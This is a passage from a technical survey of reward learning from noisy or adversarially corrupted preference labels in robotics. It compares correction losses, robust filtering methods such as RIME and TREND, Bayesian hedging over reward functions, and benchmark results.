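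Learning can still work with a high error rate when data are plentiful. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) drew 300,000 labels at random from the Bradley-Terry model, so that 33.6% of them differed from the noiseless answer. The scaling trend seen with noiseless labels persisted with a slightly looser fit, though the paper's theory predicts the trend only with more comparisons. Uniform flips at that rate would multiply the number of labels needed by about nine. The noise in this test was less harmful than uniform flips because Bradley-Terry noise falls mostly on pairs that are nearly equal in quality.

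### What a learner who knows the error rate can correct

If ε is known, training can correct for the distortion on average. The most direct way is to keep the same reward model but fit ε + (1 − 2ε)P(A ≻ B) to the labels instead of P(A ≻ B). Christiano and colleagues assume that people answer at random 10% of the time, which corresponds to ε = 0.05 because a random answer is wrong half the time. If both the Bradley-Terry model and ε are correct, the fitted scores approach the true ones as data accumulate.

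Chowdhury and colleagues correct the loss instead. Write ℓ for the usual cross-entropy loss on the recorded label and ℓ′ for the loss on the opposite label. Their corrected loss is

((1 − ε)ℓ − εℓ′) / (1 − 2ε)

Suppose ε = 0.1 and the reward model gives the better clip a lead of 1.5. The ordinary loss is 0.20 if the label is right and 1.70 if it is wrong. The corrected loss is 0.01 for a right label and 1.89 for a wrong one. Over nine right labels and one wrong one, the corrected loss averages 0.20, which equals the ordinary loss for a right label.

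The correction works only on average, and it makes the loss on individual labels more erratic. The corrected loss can even fall below zero. If a pair has only one label, the loss on that pair falls without limit as the network widens the gap between the two scores, so a flexible network can lower its total loss by exaggerating its scores. Chowdhury and colleagues assume bounded scores when they bound the variance. In practice, an engineer would have to limit the scores or stop training early.

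Practitioners often use label smoothing, which adds the two terms, (1 − ε)ℓ + εℓ′, where the corrected loss subtracts them. Smoothing discourages extreme scores, but wrong labels already pull the observed preferences toward 50%, and smoothing pulls them further. If 10% of labels are flipped, a true preference of 99% appears as 89% in the data, and a model trained with smoothing at ε = 0.1 learns 81%. Smoothing may still help when data are scarce and the network would otherwise memorise wrong labels, but it does not recover the true scores.

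All of this requires a value for ε. As with demonstrations, mixed answers on a single pair cannot provide one, because they may reflect either slips or a weak preference. Chowdhury and colleagues choose ε by cross-validation, checking which value works best on data held out of training. Another option is to mix in pairs with an obvious answer and measure how often the teacher gets them wrong. That rate is a fair estimate of ε if flips are uniform, but it will be too low if the teacher errs mostly on hard pairs.

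### A loss that does not need the error rate

Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, propose a loss called Soft-TAC that needs no estimate of ε. For a pair of clips whose predicted returns differ by g = R(A) − R(B), the loss is

1 − y · tanh(kg)

where y is 1 if the teacher chose A and −1 if the teacher chose B, and k sets how steeply the loss responds to the gap. When k is very large, a pair in the recorded order costs 0 and a pair in the opposite order costs 2.

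Suppose the teacher mislabels a certain pair with probability η. The expected loss is 2η for putting that pair in its true order and 2(1 − η) for putting it in the wrong order, so the true order has the lower loss whenever η is below one half. If this holds for every pair, a reward function that orders every pair correctly has the lowest expected loss, even if η varies from pair to pair. The guarantee therefore covers many structured mistakes, which a single value of ε cannot describe. Ordinary cross-entropy has no such guarantee, because its loss is unbounded and a few labels that contradict confident predictions can outweigh many correct labels.

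However, the proof requires an error rate below one half on every pair, which excludes the teacher who mislabels two thirds of the comparisons between fully and partly seated pegs. It also requires some available reward function to agree with all the clean labels. Otherwise, training must compromise between pairs, and unequal error rates can change which compromise is best. Finally, the proof takes k to infinity, where the loss becomes a step with no slope for gradient descent to follow. That limiting loss depends only on how the clips are ordered, so it doesn't determine how much better one clip is than another.

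Muslimani and colleagues' driving experiment illustrates the mechanism. They labelled pairs of laps in the racing simulator Gran Turismo 7 by lap time and learned how much reward to give for progress along the track. Some pairs did not fit the simple reward model. Under cross-entropy, the gradients from these pairs cancelled those from the others, and the weight on progress stopped at 0.5. With Soft-TAC the weight reached 7.0, and cars trained on the resulting reward averaged 271 seconds a lap, compared with 278 for cross-entropy. In Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task, one person's 148 labels led to 70% success with Soft-TAC and 50% with cross-entropy, a difference that could easily be chance. None of these experiments added wrong labels at a known rate, so they do not directly test the theorem.

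### When an attacker chooses the labels

An attacker can place mistakes where they matter most. Suppose 100 of 10,000 labels compare gentle insertions with forceful ones. Flipping each label with 1% probability would reverse about one of those 100, but an attacker allowed to change 1% of the dataset could reverse them all.

*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem for offline learning, in which the robot learns from a fixed dataset without further practice. In its contamination model, an attacker sees all N comparisons, may then change up to a fraction ε of them in any way, and can alter the clips as well as the labels.

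The method first filters and rescales the features that describe the clips, because an attacker could also plant strange clips. It then fits a reward model, drops the share ε of comparisons that the current rewards make least likely, fits again, and repeats until the fit stops improving. A second algorithm, which also has to be robust to corrupted data, then computes a policy from the learned rewards.

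How well this works depends on coverage, meaning how fully the dataset explores the ways in which behaviour can differ. Mandal and colleagues consider three conditions:

- Uniform coverage requires the compared clips to differ from each other in every feature direction. For the peg task, the dataset would need informative comparisons about force, speed, alignment and everything else the reward can depend on.
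- A low relative condition number is a weaker requirement. The data must vary enough only in the directions in which the target policy differs from the recorded behaviour.
- A bounded generalised coverage ratio requires the data to cover the average features of the target policy's behaviour well. The improved bound for preference labels assumes this in addition to the low relative condition number.

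Under the weaker conditions, the labels may not determine a single reward function. The algorithm then keeps all the reward functions that fit the data nearly as well as the best one and looks for a policy that performs well even under the least favourable of them.

The table gives the resulting bounds on the loss in return, omitting constants, logarithms and coverage terms. H is the number of steps and d is the number of features.

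| Coverage | Bound on the loss | Effect of reducing ε from 1% to 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | (H³ + √(Hd)) · ε, with a factor that grows slowly as ε shrinks | Somewhat less than a hundredfold reduction |
| Low relative condition number | H²d · √ε + H^(5/4) d^(3/4) · ε^(1/4) | About a threefold reduction, when the last term dominates |
| Bounded generalised coverage ratio | H²d^(3/2) · √ε | Tenfold reduction |

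These bounds show how the loss grows with ε, but they are far too loose to predict what a real robot would lose. With a reward of at most 1 per step, a 100-step attempt can lose at most 100, and H³ε reaches 100 when the attacker controls just one comparison in 10,000. The theory also assumes that rewards and the robot's movements depend linearly on known features, which is not true of neural networks working from camera images. Mandal and colleagues report only preliminary simulations in a grid world.

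### Why more data leaves a loss

In most of these results, the full bound has the form g(ε) + c/√N. More comparisons shrink the second term but not g(ε), and this limit isn't just a weakness of the algorithms.

Suppose 2% of all labels bear on whether the teacher wants gentle or firm insertions, and an attacker may change 1% of all labels. Whichever the teacher wants, the attacker can reverse half of the relevant labels. The learner then receives an even split, and no algorithm can tell the two situations apart. With 1,000 labels the split is 10 to 10, and with a million it is 10,000 to 10,000. If a wrong guess lowers the return by one unit, any learner, including one that guesses at random, loses at least half a unit on average in one of the two situations.

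The loss persists because the number of labels the attacker can change grows with the dataset. If that number were fixed, say at ten, new unaltered labels would soon outweigh the altered ones.

A related theorem makes this exact for offline reinforcement learning in which the attacker corrupts the recorded rewards and movements instead of preference labels. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, write ζ for the total corruption over n recorded attempts. In a linear world with d features and sufficiently varied data, their algorithm's loss is at most, ignoring constants and logarithms,

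H · d^(3/2) / √n + dζ / n

They also prove a matching lower bound for the second term. No algorithm can reliably get below the order of dζ/n, even if it knows ζ. This term vanishes as n grows if ζ stays fixed, but it stays constant if the attacker corrupts a fixed share of the data, because ζ then grows in proportion to n. The theorem does not cover preference labels, but the example of gentle and firm insertions shows that they face the same obstacle.

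The algorithm of Ye and colleagues gives less weight to recorded steps from situations that are rare in the data, where one false reading has the most influence. In a practical version for neural networks, these weights roughly doubled the average return over twelve combinations of simulated tasks and attacks, from 1,084 to 2,213. Adversarial corruption did not always lower the return more than random corruption. On a simulated running robot, the return was 7,300 with random changes to the rewards and 1,017 with adversarial ones, but it was 1,425 with random changes to the recorded movements and 4,144 with adversarial ones. A worst-case theorem covers the most damaging attack possible, and the attack used in an experiment may be much weaker.

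### Hedging over reward functions

When the labels leave several reward functions plausible, the robot can keep a probability for each instead of committing to one, and choose a policy that does reasonably well across them. Bayes' rule starts each reward function with a prior probability and, for every label, multiplies it by the chance that a teacher with that reward function would have given that label. That chance depends on the model of the teacher's mistakes.

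Suppose there are two readings of what a teacher wants, and they are equally likely at first. In reading A, speed matters most, while in reading B, the board is fragile. The teacher, whose labels are wrong 10% of the time, then gives one label that fits A and contradicts B. This raises the probability of A to 0.9 and lowers that of B to 0.1. Policy 1 presses hard and policy 2 is careful.

| | Return under A | Return under B | Mean | Average of worst tenth | Average of worst fifth |
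|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 10 | −5 | 8.5 | −5 | 2.5 |
| Policy 2 | 8 | 6 | 7.8 | 6 | 7 |

The mean favours policy 1 and the worst tenth favours policy 2. The average over the worst cases is called the conditional value at risk, or CVaR. For a list of possible returns X, with α = 0.9 for the worst tenth and α = 0.8 for the worst fifth, the definition is

CVaR_α(X) = max over σ of ( σ − E[max(0, σ − X)] / (1 − α) )

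For policy 1 and the worst fifth, the best σ is 10. The expected shortfall below 10 is 0.1 × 15 = 1.5. Dividing by 0.2 gives 7.5, and subtracting that from 10 gives a CVaR of 2.5. This is the average of −5 and 10, because reading B fills only half of the worst fifth.

Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, proposed choosing the policy that maximises a mixture of the two criteria:

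λ · (mean return) + (1 − λ) · CVaR_α

Setting λ = 1 ignores risk, and setting λ = 0 considers only the worst cases. In the example with the worst tenth, policy 2 scores higher unless λ is above 0.94. Older methods guarded against the single worst reward function, however improbable, which can make a robot too cautious to be useful. Brown and colleagues mention a self-driving car that never merges onto a busy highway. With their mixture, an engineer can accept more risk for a robot vacuum cleaner than for a car.

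More evidence reduces the need to hedge. If the teacher gives a second, independent label in favour of A, the probability of B falls to about 1.2%. The worst tenth then consists mostly of cases in which A is right. It averages 8.2 under policy 1 and 7.8 under policy 2, so a robot that was careful after one label would now press hard.

For a task with a limited number of states and known dynamics, Brown and colleagues turn the problem into a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently. They tested this method on deciding when to replace parts in an ageing machine, where waiting cost little on average but carried a small risk of a very large cost. The policy that maximised average return never replaced anything. Policies with lower λ sometimes replaced parts, which slightly reduced their average return but made their worst cases much better.

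*Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) extends the idea to continuous movements and unknown dynamics. Its method, PG-BROIL, evaluates each batch of practice attempts under every candidate reward function, then gives extra weight to the candidates under which the current policy does worst. In the example above, with λ = 0.5 and policy 1 as the current policy, reading B has a probability of 10% but receives 55% of the weight in the next update.

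Javed and colleagues tested PG-BROIL on a simulated robot that had to collect rubbish and stay out of a grey border. It learned from three comparisons between demonstrations by a person. PG-BROIL collected 8.4 pieces per attempt, compared with 2.6 for a method that used the single best-fitting reward function and 1.6 for one that used the average reward function. The best-fitting function gave some reward for simply being in the white area, and the robot trained on it apparently did little more than stay there. Many of the other candidate reward functions penalised this, so the robot trained to hedge across them had a reason to keep collecting.

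The improvement is large, but the three comparisons were ambiguous rather than wrong, and the results are for the best of several values of λ. Training could also become unstable when λ was close to 0. Brown and colleagues note that their method doesn't guarantee safety and has no built-in protection against bad demonstrations, although it can use probabilities from one that has such protection.

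### When the candidates or the model of the teacher are wrong

Hedging can't protect against errors that arise because the teacher's true reward function is missing from the list of candidates. The rubbish-collecting robot's candidates used only three features: being in the grey area, being in the white area and picking up rubbish. If the teacher had also cared about noise, no candidate would have included it, and a policy could have scored well under all of them while being intolerably loud. More labels would not have helped, because Bayes' rule never raises a probability of zero.

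The list may also fail because no single reward function describes the labels. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey of preference learning for language models, notes that people's preferences can be circular. A teacher might prefer a fast insertion to a gentle one, a gentle one to a precise one, and a precise one to a fast one, because a different quality stands out in each comparison. No assignment of scores can reproduce this cycle. The survey also cites a proof that comparisons of two items cannot reveal how many teachers hold each preference; finding that out requires rankings of three or more items.

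Hedging can fail if the robot's model of the teacher is wrong, even when the right reward function is on the list. Suppose the robot in the earlier example believes that the teacher errs 1% of the time, when the true rate is 10%. After one label it gives reading B a probability of 0.01 instead of 0.1. The average of the worst tenth is then 8.5 for policy 1 and 7.8 for policy 2, so the robot chooses policy 1 and presses hard despite hedging. A robot that considered both error rates equally likely would give reading B a probability of 0.055 and choose policy 2, the careful one. Hedging over models of the teacher as well as over rewards is therefore worthwhile, although it helps only if one of the models is roughly right.

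Researchers disagree about how much a slightly wrong model of the teacher can matter. The main theorems on this question concern demonstrations, but they also bear on preference labels because the usual models of both have the same form. A "Boltzmann-rational" teacher chooses actions with a probability that rises exponentially with their value, and the Bradley-Terry model treats a choice between two clips in much the same way.

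Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that for any dataset of continuous actions, there is a teacher whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the assumed model but whose true reward is very far from the inferred one. This teacher strongly prefers exactly the actions in the dataset. If each of these actions occupies a tiny part of the possible range, the teacher hardly differs from the model overall. However, the inference uses only the recorded actions, where the model is badly wrong. Hong and colleagues consider such a teacher unlikely in practice.

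Their positive result bounds the expected squared error in the reward parameters by

(2 / c) · D_KL

where D_KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, here the teacher's behaviour and the model's. Halving the model's error then halves the bound. The number c measures how sharply the log-probability of each action curves downwards as the reward parameters change. The result requires c to be positive everywhere, which excludes the artificial teacher, but Hong and colleagues also give a simple navigation problem that violates the condition.

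They tested the prediction with ten people who played Lunar Lander and often crashed because they misjudged gravity. A network trained on these games was used as the true teacher. As the assumed model moved from near-perfect play towards this network, the error in the inferred position of the landing pad shrank. This is encouraging, but the reward had only one unknown number, and the assumed model improved by moving straight towards the correct model, which researchers don't know when they try to improve a model of human error.

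In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measure error with a distance between 0 and 1 that is 0 only when two reward functions rank all policies in the same order. They object to using the distance between reward parameters because doubling every reward changes the parameters a lot without changing how policies rank, while reversing the sign of rewards that are all very small barely changes the parameters but makes the best policy the worst.

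By this measure, no continuous model of the teacher is safe against even arbitrarily small errors if the set of possible rewards is broad enough. For example, a teacher who slightly prefers the left side of the board may choose it 50.5% of the time, and one who slightly prefers the right may choose left 49.5% of the time. An error of one percentage point in the model is enough to confuse the two, and they rank policies in opposite orders. This is a maximal error by the measure even though neither teacher cares much, so the theorem is less alarming than it sounds. Skalse and Abate accept that a different measure or a narrower set of rewards might allow better guarantees.

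Their results on specific assumptions are more useful. A slightly wrong discount factor (how much less the teacher values later rewards) or a slightly wrong model of how actions change the world can produce a reward function nearly unrelated to the true one. Their earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), had shown that a wrong temperature, which describes how randomly a Boltzmann-rational teacher acts, doesn't change the ranking of policies. It only multiplies all rewards by a constant. A wrong flip rate can change the ranking because it shrinks large gaps more than small ones, as it did for the fast and slow insertion policies.

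Simulations by Chan, Critch and Dragan in *Human irrationality* (2021) suggest that how the robot models its teacher can matter more than how irrational the teacher is. When the robot knew the simulated teacher's type of bias, the bias sometimes hurt its inference and sometimes helped. Assuming that every teacher was Boltzmann-rational hurt inference far more than the differences between biases did. In one grid world, a short-sighted teacher walked to a nearby reward because it didn't look far enough ahead to see a better one. The robot assumed that the teacher had seen both, and concluded that the distant reward could not be worth much more.

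## Experiments with simulated teachers who flip labels at random

The theorems on label mistakes describe an idealised learner, often one with a simple reward function and well-chosen data. Experiments show how the same mistakes affect a neural network that trains a robot. Most of these experiments use a program as the teacher, because a person would need hours to label the clips for one training run, and a fair comparison takes many runs of several methods. The exact reward that a person has in mind is also unknown. A program labels clips immediately according to a known reward, at an error rate the experimenter sets, and the experimenter can score the finished policy by that same reward.

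### The simulated teachers of B-Pref

The teachers that most of this work uses come from *B-Pref*, the 2021 benchmark. Earlier studies had simulated teachers who never erred, which Lee and colleagues considered unrealistic. Their program adds up the true reward in each of two clips and then takes four steps:

1. If both totals are below a threshold, it skips the pair.
2. If the totals are nearly equal, it declares a tie, and each clip gets a label of one half.
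3. Otherwise it picks a winner with the Bradley-Terry probability. A setting β controls how sharply the choice depends on reward, and a setting γ reduces the weight of the earlier steps in a clip.
4. With probability ε, it reports the other clip as the winner.

Both thresholds are 10% of the total reward the current policy gets, on average, over the length of a clip, so they rise as the robot improves. Each of the six teachers departs from perfect judgement in at most one way.

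| Teacher | Setting | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | β infinite | Always names the clip with more reward |
| Stoc | β = 1 | Errs mostly on close pairs: 27% of the time when the totals differ by 1, and 0.7% when they differ by 5 |
| Mistake | ε = 0.1 | Reverses 10% of labels, whatever the clips show |
| Skip | Skip threshold on | Gives no label when both clips are poor |
| Equal | Tie threshold on | Declares a tie when the clips are about equally good |
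| Myopic | γ = 0.9 | Puts about 65% of the weight on the last ten steps of a 50-step clip |

The benchmark has four simulated tasks. In two, a robot learns to walk on two legs (Walker) or four (Quadruped). In the other two, a robot arm learns to press a button (Button Press) or sweep a ball into a hole (Sweep Into). The robot receives exact measurements instead of camera images, and the true reward gives credit at every step, which makes learning easier than in many real tasks.

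The main method in the comparison was PEBBLE, which Lee, Smith and Abbeel had introduced earlier in 2021 and which later studies use as their baseline. Before the teacher labels anything, the policy practises reaching states unlike those it has already visited, so that the first clips the teacher sees are varied. The usual loop of labelling and practice follows. Whenever the reward model changes, PEBBLE rescores all the robot's stored experience so that the policy can keep learning from old attempts. In these experiments, the teacher labelled the pairs of clips on which three copies of the reward model disagreed most.

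PEBBLE and an updated version of Christiano and colleagues' 2017 method did fairly well with the Oracle, Skip and Equal teachers. Both often did poorly with the Mistake and Stoc teachers, which sometimes give wrong labels. On Quadruped, skipped pairs and ties led to better policies than perfect labels, perhaps because forcing a choice between two similar clips exaggerates a trivial difference.

In *RIME*, Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024) later ran PEBBLE with the same kinds of teacher. On Quadruped, its average return was 620 with the Oracle, 776 with Skip, 743 with Equal and 623 with Myopic, but only 292 when the teacher flipped 10% of the labels. Individual runs varied widely, but the pattern suggests a simple precaution: giving the teacher a "can't tell" key.

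When only the simulated teacher's error rate changes, any drop in performance must come from the flipped labels. But random flips don't reproduce the errors people make when they tire, change their minds about the task, or repeatedly misjudge the same detail for the same reason. A method's success with the Mistake teacher is therefore evidence only of how it handles random slips. Li and colleagues found that several kinds of patterned mistakes often do more damage than uniform flips.

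### How RIME filters labels

RIME keeps PEBBLE's loop but checks each label against the reward model before training on it. A neural network trained on partly wrong labels tends to learn the general pattern first and memorise the exceptions later. A label that strongly contradicts a half-trained model is therefore probably wrong.

RIME measures disagreement by the label's cross-entropy loss,

d = −ln P(labelled winner)

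where P is the probability that the reward model gives to the clip the teacher chose. It is 0.11 when P is 0.9, 0.69 when P is one half and 2.3 when P is 0.1.

A short argument gives the cut-off. Suppose that d is at most ρ for every correct label. The model then gives the true winner a probability of at least e^(−ρ). A wrong label names the other clip, whose probability is at most 1 − e^(−ρ), so its disagreement is at least

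−ln(1 − e^(−ρ)) ≈ −ln ρ + ρ/2

If ρ, the upper bound on disagreement for correct labels, is 0.3, every wrong label has a disagreement of at least 1.35, so any cut-off between those values separates the two groups. The ranges overlap once ρ exceeds 0.69, which happens if the model misranks even one correctly labelled pair, so the theorem guarantees separation only for a model that already ranks all those pairs correctly. Since nobody knows which labels are correct, RIME sets ρ to the largest disagreement among the labels it used in the last update.

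The filter also has to allow for change. As the policy improves, the clips show behaviour that the reward model has never seen, and a surprising label may then be right. RIME therefore adds a margin to the threshold:

τ = −ln ρ + ρ/2 + β·s

Here s is the standard deviation of the disagreements, and β (unrelated to the setting in B-Pref) falls from 3 to 1 during training. RIME uses labels with d below τ unchanged. If d exceeds 6.9, which means the model gives the labelled winner less than a one in a thousand chance, RIME reverses the label and uses it. It leaves out the labels in between. RIME sorts the labels again each time it updates the reward model, so a label left out early can return later.

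Suppose that in Button Press, clip A shows the arm pushing the button, clip B shows it hovering nearby, and the teacher accidentally chooses B. The table shows what happens to this label as the reward model improves. The early threshold assumes ρ = 0.6 and s = 0.8, and 0.71 is where the threshold settled in the real Button Press experiments.

| Stage | Model's lead for A | Probability of B | Disagreement d | Threshold τ | What RIME does |
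|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 1 | 0.27 | 1.3 | 3.2 | Uses the wrong label |
| Later | 2 | 0.12 | 2.1 | 0.71 | Leaves it out |
| Late | 8 | 0.0003 | 8.0 | 0.71 | Reverses it |

A threshold of 0.71 corresponds to a probability of 0.49, so by the end of training RIME uses almost no label that contradicts its model, apart from those it reverses. This works well if the model is right about most pairs. But if the model has learned something false about one kind of pair, RIME discards the teacher's correct labels for those pairs and may eventually reverse them.

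The reward model's starting point therefore matters. PEBBLE explores before it has any labels, then starts the labelled phase with an untrained reward model. When many of the first labels are wrong, the resulting rewards can quickly erase what the policy learned while exploring. RIME uses what Cheng and colleagues call a warm start, in which the reward model learns during exploration to predict the bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. The labels then gradually change the model.

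Cheng and colleagues tested these parts separately, with 30% of labels reversed. On Button Press, PEBBLE succeeded 22% of the time. Adding only the warm start gave 26%, adding only the filter gave 65%, and adding both gave 80%. On Walker, which had far fewer labels, neither part helped much alone, but together they raised the return from 431 to 741. Holding the threshold at 0.7 throughout, close to its usual final value, reduced success on Button Press from 80% to 65%. This suggests the tolerance early in training matters.

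### Results with 30% of labels reversed

The table compares RIME with PEBBLE and with four general-purpose remedies for wrong labels, each added to PEBBLE. The ± figures are standard deviations between training runs. Walker and Quadruped returns can reach about 1,000.

| Method | Button Press (success, %) | Hammer (success, %) | Walker (return) | Quadruped (return) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 22.0 ± 13.8 | 8.6 ± 4.8 | 431 ± 157 | 125 ± 38 |
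| Label smoothing | 27.8 ± 21.0 | 4.2 ± 2.3 | 425 ± 172 | 117 ± 32 |
| t-CE loss | 36.0 ± 35.2 | 20.2 ± 31.4 | 548 ± 240 | 234 ± 47 |
| Absolute-error loss | 71.2 ± 31.0 | 17.8 ± 26.9 | 453 ± 295 | 246 ± 22 |
| Dropping the worst-fitting labels | 74.1 ± 20.9 | 37.6 ± 26.1 | 572 ± 247 | 295 ± 194 |
| RIME | 80.0 ± 27.7 | 58.5 ± 42.0 | 741 ± 139 | 301 ± 184 |

Label smoothing made almost no difference, as Lee and colleagues also found with 10% of labels flipped. This fits the theory, in which smoothing weakens preferences that the flips have already weakened.

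The absolute-error loss is 1 minus the probability of the labelled winner, which equals half the Soft-TAC loss of Muslimani and colleagues with k = ½. The experiment therefore directly tests, at a known error rate, a loss whose guarantee holds only as k grows without limit. The loss more than tripled success on Button Press but helped much less on Hammer, where the arm must hammer a screw into a wall, and hardly at all on Walker.

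The strongest method competing with RIME discards a gradually increasing share of labels, up to 30%, which is the true error rate. A user would not normally know this rate, and RIME does not need it. On Button Press and Quadruped, RIME's lead over this method is small compared with the differences between runs, but it is clearer on Walker.

RIME's average of 58.5% on Hammer has a standard deviation of 42 points. Since success rates can only lie between 0 and 100%, a spread that wide means many runs ended near one extreme or the other. An engineer who trains a single policy this way could easily get a useless one. Hammer is difficult even with the Oracle's perfect labels, with which PEBBLE averaged 37% and RIME 56%.

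RIME did not outperform PEBBLE on every task. On Cheetah, a simulated running task, RIME averaged 602 across five error rates up to 30%, while PEBBLE averaged 605. Three methods that build on PEBBLE to learn more from each label, and so also learn more from the wrong ones, did worse than PEBBLE on all six tasks.

### The trade between error rate and number of labels

The Button Press results above come from 20,000 labels, twice as many as Cheng and colleagues used at low error rates. They also varied the number of labels and the error rate separately.

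| Button Press | 10% wrong, 10,000 labels | 20% wrong, 10,000 labels | 20% wrong, 20,000 labels | 30% wrong, 10,000 labels | 30% wrong, 20,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RIME | 99.9% | 92.2% | 93.4% | 38.8% | 80.0% |
| PEBBLE | 93.1% | 21.6% | 26.2% | 17.8% | 22.0% |

RIME performs almost as well when 20% of the labels are wrong, but it fails at 30% unless it gets more labels. PEBBLE fails at 20%, and doubling the labels hardly helps because it has no filter, so its network also fits the mistakes in the extra labels.

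A filter also needs enough labels to work. On Hammer with 20,000 labels and 30% errors, RIME succeeded 1.8% of the time and PEBBLE 15.7%. The 58.5% in the earlier table took 80,000 labels, four times as many. In the theory of uniform flips, going from 10% to 30% errors also multiplies the labels needed by four, but with only one such comparison, the match could be a coincidence.

Five students who labelled clips for RIME needed about five minutes for 100 labels, not counting waiting time. At that pace, 20,000 labels would take about 17 hours and 80,000 about 67 hours. For a task like Hammer, a team might do better to spend part of that time reducing the error rate.

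At error rates above 40%, RIME still performed poorly with ten times as many labels. On Walker with 45% errors, its return was 164 with 1,000 labels and 313 with 10,000. With 10,000 labels and 50% errors, where the labels contain no information, its return was 217. In theory, offsetting the errors takes 25 times as many labels at a 40% error rate and 100 times as many at 45%, so we would not expect a tenfold increase to be enough.

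### Several models and a few demonstrations

RIME's filter can reinforce its own errors because the same model judges the labels and learns from them. *TREND* (Huang, Levy and colleagues, 2025) instead trains three reward models that select labels for one another. Each model picks the 60% of labels in a batch that best fit its predictions, and the next model in a circle trains on them. The models start from different random weights and see the data in different orders, so they tend to make different errors, and a wrong label that one has learned may still fit another's predictions poorly.

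TREND also uses one to three demonstrations of the task. The policy learns to imitate them before training on labels begins and keeps training on them afterwards, so part of its training data is free of label mistakes.

With 40% of labels reversed, TREND succeeded more than 80% of the time on Button Press, Hammer and a drawer-opening task. PEBBLE and RIME did far worse, even with the same demonstrations. On Button Press at this error rate, PEBBLE failed completely. Exchanging labels among the three models raised success to about 40%, and adding a single demonstration raised it to about 90%. On Hammer, a version in which each model selected its own training labels did better than PEBBLE but worse than the full method, so the exchange does help.

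Huang and colleagues also measured how many of the labels that passed the filter were correct. On Hammer with 40% errors, about 80% were, so filtering halved the error rate. The models keep 60% of each batch, so out of every 100 labels they keep about 48 correct and 12 wrong ones, and discard about 12 correct and 28 wrong ones. However, the wrong labels that remain are those the models score as most plausible, so they may do more or less harm than random ones.

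TREND has advantages that a real project might lack. It keeps 60% of the labels, exactly the share that is correct at the highest error rate, although nearby values also worked fairly well. It also assumes flawless demonstrations, which a teacher who mislabels two clips in five may not provide. Each result averages only five runs.

Huang and colleagues also replaced the program with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 Google model, which judged images of the robot. On the drawer task, 36.4% of its labels were wrong, yet TREND still reached about 90%, compared with about 20% for a method without a filter. This result is encouraging because Gemini's mistakes were not uniformly random flips. On the other two tasks, the error rate reached 50%, and TREND also performed poorly.

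### Learning what the preferred clips have in common

TREND and RIME both try to find the wrong labels, whereas SARA, the method in *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz, 2025), makes each label matter less. It splits the labelled pairs into a pile of preferred clips and a pile of rejected clips. A neural network learns to summarise any random half of a pile as a list of numbers. Training brings summaries of the same pile closer together and moves summaries of different piles apart. The robot's reward is the similarity between its behaviour so far and the summary of the whole preferred pile. A reversed label puts one poor clip among many good ones, so the summary should change little.

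The experiments were offline, and each began with 100 to 500 pairs labelled by people. Rajaram and colleagues then reversed 10%, 20% or 40% of the labels that were not ties. The "0%" condition therefore still includes any mistakes the people made. The table averages the published normalised returns over six datasets, four of simulated robots hopping or walking and two of an arm working in a kitchen.

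| Method | No added flips | 10% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARA | 78 | 78 | 78 | 71 |
| Preference Transformer (a reward model) | 77 | 77 | 67 | 61 |
| The same, dropping the worst-fitting labels | 75 | 74 | 71 | 64 |
| DPPO (no reward model) | 70 | 68 | 55 | 52 |

On average, SARA holds steady up to 20% added flips and every method does worse at 40%, but individual results vary widely. On one hopping dataset, DPPO scored 108 with no added flips and 29 with 20%, while SARA stayed between 80 and 85. SARA's standard deviation there was 48 over eight runs with no added flips. Rajaram and colleagues report a statistically significant advantage over each rival, but they count the same six datasets at four error rates as 24 separate comparisons, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

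These datasets may also not be a demanding test. Training on the simulator's true reward averaged 76, slightly less than SARA scored with 20% added flips. On one walking dataset with 40% added flips, the Preference Transformer's rewards were slightly negatively correlated with the true rewards, yet the resulting policy scored 94, compared with 108 for the true reward. Offline methods usually keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour, so a policy trained on good recordings can score well even with a bad reward model. But SARA's rewards correlated better with the true rewards than the other methods' did in every condition, which is more direct evidence that the method works.

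### Newer methods and mixed groups of teachers

Two papers from 2026 extended these tests to other kinds of learning and found similar limits. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reversed labels on four Quadruped tasks. As the error rate approached 50%, its offline method and a rival both did worse, and the new method's lead shrank. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) used labels to learn which behaviour is dangerous, and measured the distance between the learned and true distributions of costs. On a navigation task with 10% errors, the distance was 37 for the new method and 60 for a standard Bradley-Terry model. With 30% errors, the new method lost this advantage, with a distance of 83 compared with 80 for the standard model.

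*RoDiF* (Vatsa, Xie and Jin, 2026) adjusts diffusion policies, which produce a movement by starting from random numbers and refining them in several steps. It does so directly, without a reward model, and uses each label to rule out policies that contradict it. If labels ruled policies out permanently, a single wrong label could eliminate the best one. RoDiF rules policies out more cautiously, so inconsistent labels have little influence, and it needs no estimate of how the mistakes arise. Vatsa and colleagues report strong performance on long manipulation tasks with 30% of labels corrupted.

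Other researchers use information about who gave each label. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, simulate many users who each rate a few clips as good or bad. Their method groups users whose ratings fit the same reward model, retrains each group's model on its members' ratings, and repeats both steps. Pooling ratings reduces the effect of random mistakes, while keeping several groups helps avoid treating minority preferences as mistakes. In simulated walking and running tasks, the method worked better for users than one shared policy or a separate policy for each user, and this result held at several levels of added noise.

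Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, learn a trust value α for each teacher along with the reward model. The probability that a teacher prefers clip A to clip B becomes

1 / (1 + exp(−α(R(A) − R(B))))

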